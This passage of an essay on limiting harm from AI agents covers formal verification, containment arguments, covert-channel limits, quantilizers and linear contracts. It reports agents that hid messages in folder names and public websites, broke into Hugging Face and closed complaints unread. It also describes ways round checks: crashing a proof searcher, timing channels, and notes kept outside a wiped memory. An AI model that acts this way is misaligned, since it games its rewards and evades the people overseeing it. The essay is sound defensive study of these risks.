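In *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020) built the first model detailed enough to show the key reinstallation attacks. It included the handshake, the encryption and a power-saving mode that can help an attacker, though it might seem irrelevant to security. When they left out the countermeasures, the attacks appeared in the model. They then proved that some of the later countermeasures keep the keys secret and prevent a much larger class of attacks. Reproducing known failures is a good test of a model, but it can't reveal an omission that has never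 caused a known failure.

### Swapping a list of actions for a list of assumptions

In each of these cases, the defenders replaced a list of actions with a list of assumptions, which is usually better for an overseer. A blocklist has to grow as the agent gets better at finding ways around it, but seL4's assumptions stay the same whatever program runs on it. A more capable agent gains nothing unless one of these assumptions is false or the specification omits the property the agent breaks.

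Assumptions can also be easier to test than actions. The parts where Fonseca and colleagues found bugs typically contain only a few hundred lines of code. The tests they built for those parts detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

People still have to check the assumptions they write down. The proofs about WPA2's encryption stated that packet numbers must not repeat, and someone could have asked whether the handshake guaranteed this. Assumptions that nobody noticed making are much harder to check. A proof checker will reject a step that relies on an unstated fact about the model, but it would have accepted the proof about Sara and Paul's counters without warning that the model left out time. Someone who has never thought of timing will leave it out of a model just as they would leave it out of a blocklist.

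| Case | Did specialists already know the route? | Did it use a permitted action? |
|---|---|---|
| Extra commands in Verdi | Yes. Programmers know that special characters in a request can cause this. | Yes. The server accepted the request. |
| Repeated messages in Chapar | Yes. Engineers know that networks can repeat messages. | Yes. It needed no attacker. |
| Reinstalled key in WPA2 | Partly. They knew that repeated packet numbers were dangerous, but not that the handshake could cause them. | Partly. The router was allowed to resend a message, but the attacker had to block the phone's reply. |
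| Timing channels in seL4 | Yes. Lampson described such channels in 1973. | Yes. Programs may run and measure time. |

A specialist could have warned the designers in most of these cases. An experienced network engineer might notice the mistakes in Verdi and Chapar within an afternoon, if somebody showed them the assumptions in plain language.

### The argument from the halting problem

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; final version 2021) argues mathematically that no overseer could strictly contain a superintelligence. The argument assumes that a superintelligence would include every program that a general-purpose computer can run, with input that might be as complex as the state of the world. Strict containment would require simulating such a program, which is infeasible in theory and in practice, according to the paper.

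The argument uses the *halting problem*. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop on that input.

Suppose we had a perfect harm checker that could determine whether running any given program would harm people. For any harmless program T, we could write a new program that runs T and then, if T stops, does something harmful. The new program harms people exactly when T stops, so checking it for harm would tell us whether T stops. Because we could do this for any harmless T, we could use the checker to solve the halting problem. Turing proved that this is impossible, so there can be no perfect harm checker.

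The proof is correct, but it has little to do with superintelligence. The same reasoning, with "prints the letter A" in place of "does something harmful", shows that no program can always tell whether another will ever print an A. Yet we can easily tell that a program that adds two numbers, prints the total in digits and stops will never print an A.

The halting problem rules out a checker that gives the right answer about every program, but it is still possible to prove facts about particular programs. An overseer could use a checker that answers either "safe" or "can't tell", and run only the programs marked "safe". This checker would reject some harmless programs, but it need never approve a harmful one if its definition of harm is correct.

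Turing's theorem on the halting problem applies to machines whose memory can grow without limit, but real computers have limited memory. A computer with one gigabyte of memory and no outside input has about 2^8,000,000,000 possible states, so in principle someone could follow any program until it either stopped or repeated a state and would therefore run forever. The theorem doesn't rule this out, but there are too many states for anyone to do it in practice.

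Alfonseca and colleagues could reply that an overseer can't choose an easy program if the agent writes and runs its own. Many current agents do. But the overseer can still prove something about the agent's surroundings. The proof about Paul's counter didn't depend on how Sara chose her commands. Even if she had followed a program that nobody could analyse, Paul would have seen the same number.

But the proof about Paul's counter covers numbers in a machine, while people want to know about harm. If the agent may send reports to a person, the overseer needs some account of what that person might do after reading them.

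### Proofs about AI in the physical world

David Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend proofs to AI systems that act in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes approaches that each have three parts. A *world model* describes how the system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of violating the specification.

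The world model should cover every possible effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate what could happen. It doesn't have to describe everything else. Suppose a robot arm can reach 1.2 metres and people stand at least 3 metres away. The model might assume only that the arm stays within 1.5 metres. If that is enough to show that the arm can't touch anyone, nobody has to predict how it will move.

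This guarantee fails if the arm picks up a spanner and throws it. If the arm's hand can move at 5 metres per second, a spanner released at 45 degrees travels about

5² / 9.8 ≈ 2.6 metres

before it falls back to the height of release, and further if it falls to the floor. Released 1.5 metres from the base, it could easily reach someone 3 metres away. The designers could add thrown objects to the model and move people back, still without predicting the arm's movements. But they would have to realise that the arm could throw things.

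Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that proof is the only way people can be sure of controlling powerful AI. They expected AI to make this feasible by doing much of the verification work. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but a computer can check one easily, so people could accept a proof from an AI system they didn't trust, as long as they trusted the small program that checked it.

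Critics doubt that anyone can build an adequate world model. Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having a complete set of rules that a verifier could reason from. He thought that even with such rules, it would be very hard to measure the starting conditions accurately enough.

Supporters can answer part of this objection. A model that overestimates what could happen doesn't need exact rules or measurements, as the robot arm shows. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also allows a guarantee to use a set of world models, so designers who disagree about the physics could require the system to be safe under all of them. This wouldn't help if every model left out the same thing.

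Doubt about the model also limits how much the guarantee is worth. Suppose a verifier shows that the chance of harm is at most one in a million if the model is adequate, and the designers think there is a 1 per cent chance that it isn't. The most they can conclude is that the chance of harm is at most

0.01 + 0.000001 ≈ 1 per cent.

A proof a thousand times as strong would barely change this figure, so designers would do better to improve the model or choose a task whose effects they understand well. For example, a machine that only returns checked proofs of mathematical statements is a much better candidate for this kind of proof than an agent that runs a hospital.

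AI is already making proofs easier to produce, as it did in 2025 work on the Kakeya problem with AlphaEvolve. If AI-assisted proofs become routine for software, companies may be able to verify programs that would take people far too long to verify themselves.

Overseers can prove that a system meets its specification and still have specified the wrong thing. For example, a sorting program that always returns an empty list, as GenProg's did, can be proved to produce output that is in order. An agent rewarded for producing verified programs might also find faults in the verification tools. In the version of IronFleet that Fonseca and colleagues examined, it would only have had to crash the program that searches for proofs to get its own program passed as verified.

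## Limiting the harm from options nobody has listed

An overseer who can't prove that an agent has no harmful option left can still limit the harm such an option could do. A bank does this when it caps a customer's cash machine withdrawals at £300 a day. The cap limits what a thief can take, whether the thief stole the card, copied it or used a method the bank has never heard of.

Overseers can limit the harm an agent does without listing the harmful options. They can block every action they haven't approved, restrict how much the agent can communicate, make it search less hard for high scores, or reward it in proportion to what it achieves. Each approach depends on an assumption that may be false.

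### Refusing whatever nobody has approved

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight principles for designing secure systems. One of them, *fail-safe defaults*, is that a system should refuse every request unless somebody has given permission. They credit the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965.

Their argument is partly about how people discover mistakes. A user who needs something the administrator forgot to permit will soon complain, but nobody has a reason to complain about something the administrator forgot to forbid, so that mistake can go unnoticed for years.

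Suppose an agent's computer offers 1,000 functions, and the agent could do harm with 200 of them. An overseer who writes a blocklist and recognises 95 per cent of the dangerous functions leaves 10 open by mistake. Now suppose the agent needs only 12 functions for its job, 3 of them dangerous. An overseer who permits only those 12 and misses dangers at the same 5 per cent rate will overlook 0.15 dangerous functions on average. The other dangerous functions among the 12 also stay open because the job needs them, but the overseer knows to watch them.

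Combinations also become manageable. The 12 functions form 66 pairs, which one person could examine in a few days, while 1,000 functions form 499,500.

Saltzer and Schroeder also advised designers to share as little as possible between users, because information can travel through anything they share. OpenAI's agents, for example, turned a shared software service into a message board. The July board had about 1,200 agents, so that one service let about 719,400 pairs of agents communicate. Removing it closed all those connections, and nobody had to work out whether the agents were writing in files, in folder names or somewhere else. A less drastic fix would be to give each agent a private copy of the software packages, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's preference for functions that each user can treat as their own.

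Removing one shared resource doesn't help if the agents can reach another. In a different incident, OpenAI's agents shared files through a public website.

An agent may also be able to change its own permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether a user called O'Hara could ever get access to a certain file. The answer depends on whether O'Hara has permission to open the file, but also on whether O'Hara can change the file's permissions or change who is allowed to change them. An overseer who gives an agent administrator rights has to check every such level of control.

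Yudkowsky preferred approving whole kinds of strategy, which is more ambitious than approving single commands. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* recommends keeping the approved categories narrow. This can work only if the AI learns each category from examples without making it too wide.

Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* uses numbers to illustrate the difficulty. Someone tells a learner that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and that 4, 14 and 28 don't. The simplest category that fits is all odd numbers. A more cautious learner would choose the odd numbers from 3 to 19, and a still more cautious one the primes from 3 to 19. These categories admit 500, 9 and 7 of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000. A learner could also admit only the four positive examples, but then it could never do anything new.

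The same caution might stop an AI from making a poisonous burrito. If the AI has seen five good burritos, the simplest category that covers them may include burritos laced with ricin, because nobody has shown it a poisoned one and labeled it bad. A narrow category would exclude ricin even if nobody mentioned it. Yudkowsky would also have the AI plan cautiously, buying ingredients and cooking them as people normally do. If an unusual step looked much better, the AI could ask the user before taking it.

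Yudkowsky doesn't claim that this makes a very capable AI safe. If it searches hard enough for the highest-scoring thing inside a narrow category, it may still find a dangerous one. For example, an ordinary burrito can contain peanuts and kill a customer who is allergic to them.

Permitted tools fail in the same way, as OpenAI's software service did when agents put messages in folder names. An overseer who approves a tool therefore also has to consider what several agents could do with it together.

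### Restricting how much the agent can communicate

An agent that can answer only yes or no can send one of two messages. With *k* bits, each a 0 or a 1, it can send at most 2^*k* different messages, however clever it is, so ten bits allow at most 1,024.

An overseer who spent five minutes considering the consequences of each of those messages could review them all in about 85 hours. With 20 bits there are more than a million possible messages, and reviewing them at the same rate would take over 40 working years. A 2,000-character page of only letters and spaces allows more than 10^2,800 messages.

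The limit protects secrets well. The password of eight lower-case letters discussed earlier has about 209 billion possibilities. An agent that knows the password and can send an accomplice one 10-bit message can narrow these to about 204 million. At one guess a second, the accomplice would still need up to six and a half years to try them all.

Limiting how many bits an agent can send works less well for harmful decisions, because a single bit can do enormous damage if it controls something dangerous. If a reactor shuts down its cooling whenever an agent answers "no", the agent can cause an accident with one bit. The overseer has to choose what people or machines will do after each message so that even the worst answer at the worst time is tolerable.

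The overseer also has to add up what the agent sends over its whole working life. An agent that sends 10 bits a day sends 3,650 in a year, which is enough for a substantial message sent in instalments. Wiping the agent's memory each day would make it harder to continue a message, but the agent might find a note it had left outside that memory.

A limit on the agent's answers doesn't restrict other ways to send information. Suppose the agent can send its 10-bit answer during any one of 1,000 seconds. Someone who notes the time can distinguish about a million combinations of answer and time, so the agent can send nearly 20 bits instead of 10. Releasing every answer at a fixed time closes this covert channel, but the overseer has to think of timing first. Even a list of every published channel can miss many others, as Xu and colleagues found on iPhones.

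#### How much leakage the Orange Book tolerated

Security officials accepted long ago that they couldn't close every covert channel. The US National Computer Security Center set out criteria for judging secure computers in the Orange Book. According to the center's *The Rainbow Books*, it first appeared in August 1983, and the Defense Department adopted it as a standard, with a few changes, in December 1985.

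The chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* gives limits on how fast information may leak. It treats rates above 100 bits per second as high because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It treats rates below 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings. Where possible, a secure system should also be able to audit the use of any channel that may exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds.

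| Speed of the channel | Place in the guideline | Time to leak a 128-bit key | Leak in one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | Above this, "high" | 1.3 seconds | About 1 megabyte |
| 1 bit per second | Below this, acceptable in most settings | About 2 minutes | About 11 kilobytes |
| 1 bit in 10 seconds | Above this, worth auditing | About 21 minutes | About 1 kilobyte |

These limits protected large archives much better than they protected short keys. At 1 bit per second, an intruder would need about three months to copy a megabyte but only minutes to copy a short key. To protect a password from an agent, an overseer would need to set a much lower limit or change the password often.

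The guideline allowed slow channels because closing them often slows the computer for legitimate users. Auditing was supposed to compensate by detecting serious leaks without slowing anything. But Saltzer and Schroeder had warned that a clever attacker can erase the records of a break-in, so an overseer would have to keep those records where the agent can't change them.

#### Agents that only answer questions

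In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered an *oracle AI*, which acts on the world only by answering questions. They hoped this would be safer than an AI that acts freely, but found that even this narrow design was hard to control.

An oracle that writes paragraphs has a very wide channel for affecting the world through its readers. It can't send money, but it might persuade a reader to send some. The persuasion experiments of 2026 give some support to narrowing the channel, since much of the AI's advantage seemed to come from producing more information, faster. But even a 100-word message contains at least several hundred bits, so an overseer can't consider every possible message.

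An agent can do some tasks with only a few bits of output. A chess player chooses among about 35 legal moves in a typical position, which takes just over 5 bits, and a system that sorts patients into 16 levels of urgency needs 4. A 10-bit channel is enough for either choice, but an agent can't write a 10-kilobyte program through it.

A proof checker can sometimes let an agent write a long output while limiting how much information reaches the overseer. The agent might write a thousand-page proof, which a small trusted program checks. The overseer sees only one bit of information, which is whether the proof is valid. This works only if the overseer doesn't read the proof, so it doesn't help when they want the reasoning itself.

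### Making the agent search less hard

An agent that always takes the highest-scoring option will take a harmful one whenever that option scores highest. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of an AI that is supposed to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the *quantilizer*, an agent that instead chooses at random from a set of good options. She presented it at a workshop in 2016.

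The overseer begins with a *base distribution*, which assigns a probability to each action, such as the probability that an experienced human trader would take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by score, keeps the best fraction *q* and chooses one of them at random, in proportion to its original probability. If *q* is 0.01, it chooses from the top 1 per cent of what the traders might do.

Suppose we draw a million trading plans from the base distribution, and exactly one of them would crash the market. The overseer doesn't know which. In the worst case, the harmful plan scores in the top 1 per cent, along with 9,999 others. The quantilizer then has a one in 10,000 chance of picking it. An agent that maximised its score might pick it every time.

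The general argument is just as short. Let *D*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* in the base distribution, and *Q*(*a*) the probability that the quantilizer chooses it. When the quantilizer discards the worse actions, it can raise the probability of the remaining ones by a factor of at most 1/*q*:

*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*) / *q*

Now let *c*(*a*) be the harm done by action *a*, which is never negative and which nobody needs to know. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all the actions gives

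expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm from the base distribution.

If the base distribution has a one in a million chance of disaster and *q* is 0.01, the quantilizer's chance is at most 100 times as large, or one in 10,000. *Explained simply: quantilizers*, an introduction on the forum LessWrong, adds that only a quantilizer can guarantee such a limit for every possible true goal.

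| Fraction *q* | Average rank of the chosen action | Highest chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Better than 50 per cent of the base actions | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | Better than 95 per cent | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | Better than 99.5 per cent | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.0001 | Better than 99.995 per cent | 1 in 100 |
| 0.000001 | Almost the best | No useful limit |

An overseer who can't rank every action could draw 100 plans from the base distribution and take the best. A harmful plan can be chosen only if it is among the 100, and the chance of drawing it at least once is at most 100 times the chance of drawing it in a single attempt.

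This also shows how quantilizers resemble narrow channels. If people draft 1,024 plans and an agent sends a 10-bit message to choose one, the agent can raise the chance of a disaster by a factor of at most 1,024 compared with picking a plan at random. The people who wrote the plans made sure most of them were safe.

#### Where the base distribution comes from

How much the guarantee helps depends on how safe the base distribution is. If one in 1,000 trading plans in that distribution would cause a crash, setting *q* = 0.01 only limits the chance of a crash to one in 10, and a smaller *q* raises that limit.

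In *When to use quantilization* (2019), Ryan Carey gives a reason to use human behaviour as the base distribution. People who write a score may forget to penalise some failures, but they should remember the mistakes they often make. The failures they forget will then mostly be rare in the base distribution, and the quantilizer can't make a rare action common. This may not hold for harm that people do regularly without noticing, such as a trading habit that slowly makes a market less stable.

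*Explained simply: quantilizers* suggests using a language model that has learned to predict human writing but hasn't yet had reinforcement learning. The model's predictions have to be accurate even for very rare actions. If people would take a harmful action once in a million cases, but the model gives it a probability of one in 1,000, the limit is again one in 10. Such small probabilities are hard to check, because even a perfect record of 100,000 human decisions would probably not contain the action.

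Choosing *q* is also difficult. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking a random apple from a large heap in which only one is rotten, but leaves open how anyone would estimate the expected error or decide how much risk to accept. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which studies agents whose reward signal is sometimes wrong, uses a fixed threshold and likewise leaves open when an agent could adjust it for itself.

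Some people have asked whether a quantilizer should also discard the very best-scoring actions, since those are the most suspicious. According to a reply in *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, this can help when the disasters score above 99.99 per cent of actions and an action at the 99th percentile is good enough, as in stacking blocks. But the overseer has to know roughly where the disasters fall in the ranking. Discarding the top makes any harmful action that remains slightly more likely to be chosen.

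#### Disasters that take several steps

The guarantee covers only a single choice. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual moves in a row, each of which people make 1 per cent of the time. In the base distribution, the chance of all three is one in a million. Now suppose an agent quantilizes separately at each step, with *q* = 0.01. If the unusual move scores best each time, it makes up the whole of the top 1 per cent, so the agent always makes all three moves and causes the disaster. Each step multiplies the probability of the unusual move by 100, so the three steps together multiply the probability of the disaster by a million.

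The overseer can avoid this by having the agent quantilize once over complete plans, including how it would respond to whatever happens. The chance of disaster then stays at one in 10,000 or less, but the plan will be much less ambitious. Choosing from the top 1 per cent amounts to about 6.6 bits of selection, because 2^6.6 is about 100. Spread over 20 steps, that is about a third of a bit per step, which is like choosing the better of two human suggestions once every three steps and otherwise doing whatever a person might have done.

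*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to a standard mathematical model of sequential decisions. It gives an efficient way to calculate what the agent should do, but assumes that the harm from each decision is independent of the others. *Explained simply: quantilizers* gives days of stock trading as a case where this assumption can fail, because the effects of separate days can combine into something much worse. For example, a month of large sales could cause the crash that the overseer wanted to prevent, even though any one of those sales may be harmless.

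Even when choices are independent, small risks add up. An agent that makes 10,000 choices, each with a one in 10,000 chance of disaster, has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one disaster. People making the same number of choices, each with a one in a million chance of disaster, would have about a 1 per cent chance.

A quantilizer is also unlikely to do things that are extremely rare in its base distribution. If only one plan in a trillion from human chemists would lead to a certain new drug, an agent sampling from the top 1 per cent is very unlikely to pick that plan. An overseer could choose a tiny *q* to make that plan likelier, but a disaster with a base chance of one in a trillion might then become likely too. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. But best-of-100 sampling is easy enough to build, and for routine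 work a company may only want an agent a little better than an experienced employee.

### Rewarding the agent in proportion to the result

In *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (2015), the economist Gabriel Carroll considered a *principal*, such as an employer, who pays an agent according to its output. The principal knows some of the agent's possible actions, but the agent may have any number of others. Carroll asked which contract gives the principal the best guarantee, whatever those other actions are.

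Suppose the principal knows one action, which produces an output worth 100 and costs the agent 9 in effort. The principal offers 30 per cent of the output. The agent can therefore earn

0.3 × 100 − 9 = 21

by taking the action that the principal knows about. It will choose something else only if that leaves it with at least 21. Effort can't cost less than nothing, so its pay must be at least 21, and the output must be at least

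21 / 0.3 = 70.

The principal keeps 70 per cent of the output, which comes to at least 49. This minimum holds on average if the output is uncertain, and it holds however many unlisted actions the agent has. The principal might get only 49, because the agent could have an effortless action that produces 70.

| Agent's share | Output is at least | Principal keeps at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 9 |
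| 20% | 55 | 44 |
| 30% | 70 | 49 |
| 50% | 82 | 41 |
| 80% | 88.75 | 17.75 |

The principal does best here by giving the agent 30 per cent of the output. If the share is smaller, the agent loses little by switching to an easy action that produces less. A larger share raises output, but the principal gives too much of it away.

If the contract instead pays a bonus of 30 for any output of at least 50, the agent still earns 21 from the known action. But if it also has an effortless way to produce exactly 50, it can collect the whole bonus that way, leaving the principal with 20. Under the 30 per cent share, the effortless action would pay only 15, so the agent wouldn't choose it. Some other contracts can match the best proportional one in particular cases, but Carroll proved that none gives a better guarantee.

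This guarantee needs an agent that is good at pursuing its own pay, whereas a quantilizer limits harm by pursuing its score less hard. New options don't weaken the guarantee because the agent takes them only when they increase its pay, which rises and falls with the principal's output. An agent that misjudged its options might choose one that was bad for both itself and the principal.

An AI agent usually earns a reward in training instead of money, so the developer doesn't have to give away any output. In the example, a reward equal to the full output would guarantee at least 91, and a reward of ten times the output would guarantee at least 99.1. The "effort" would be whatever else training penalises, such as taking too many steps. By this calculation, the developer can get very close to 100, provided that the reward measures what the developer wants.

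#### When the output is not what it seems

In Carroll's model, the principal can measure output correctly. If the agent could make an output of zero look like 100 without any effort, it would earn 30 by doing so, which is more than the 21 it could earn honestly. The principal would pay 30 and get nothing. The mathematics would still be correct, since measured output is above 70, but measured output would no longer reflect actual output. The complaints agent did something similar when it closed complaints unread.

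Making the measurement harder to game can also make agents' honest work worse, as happened when Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from their programming agents.

Carroll also assumes that output can't fall below zero and that the principal can't make the agent pay for losses. These assumptions fit a salesperson whose worst day brings in no sales, but they fit an AI agent with internet access badly. Suppose the agent can effortlessly take a gamble that earns 300 half the time and loses 1,000 otherwise. The agent gets 90 when it wins and nothing when it loses, so it expects 45 and takes the gamble. The principal loses 395 on average.

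The harm may also fall on someone else. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, their score did not include the damage to that company. An overseer could subtract such damage from the reward, but would first have to notice it and estimate its size.

### What each limit costs in usefulness

The company with the complaints agent could use any of these limits, and would lose something different each time.

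| Limit | What the agent does | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse by default | Reads complaints, writes to customers and makes refunds of up to £50 | Solutions that need another tool, such as a courier to collect a faulty fridge |
| Narrow the channel | Chooses one of 16 standard replies, which takes 4 bits | Good answers to unusual complaints |
| Search less hard | Generates 100 responses that staff might have given and uses the best | Solutions that staff would almost never think of |
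| Reward results | Earns a reward in proportion to how many customers are satisfied a month later | Quick feedback, and the cost of asking the customers |

If an agent handles everyday complaints, limiting it to standard replies would probably lose the company very little. A fixed list of options would be useless for designing a new drug, where the value lies in finding something people haven't thought of. Rewarding the agent for results leaves it the most room to invent, but gives the least protection against harm the company doesn't measure.

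The quantilizer would only partly solve the original problem. If staff close one complaint in 1,000 unread, and the company still scores the agent by how many complaints it closes and how quickly, the agent would choose an unread closure whenever one appears among the 100 responses. That would happen with about 9.5 per cent of complaints, which is far below 100 per cent but much higher than the staff's rate of 0.1 per cent.

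The company can easily combine several limits. If the agent handles at most 200 complaints a day and can refund at most £50 for each, it can't give away more than £10,000 a day in refunds, whatever options it finds. If it can also send only standard replies, it can't talk customers out of their complaints in its own words. The agent could still send everyone the wrong standard reply, so the company would have to decide in advance whether it could accept every customer getting the worst of the 16.
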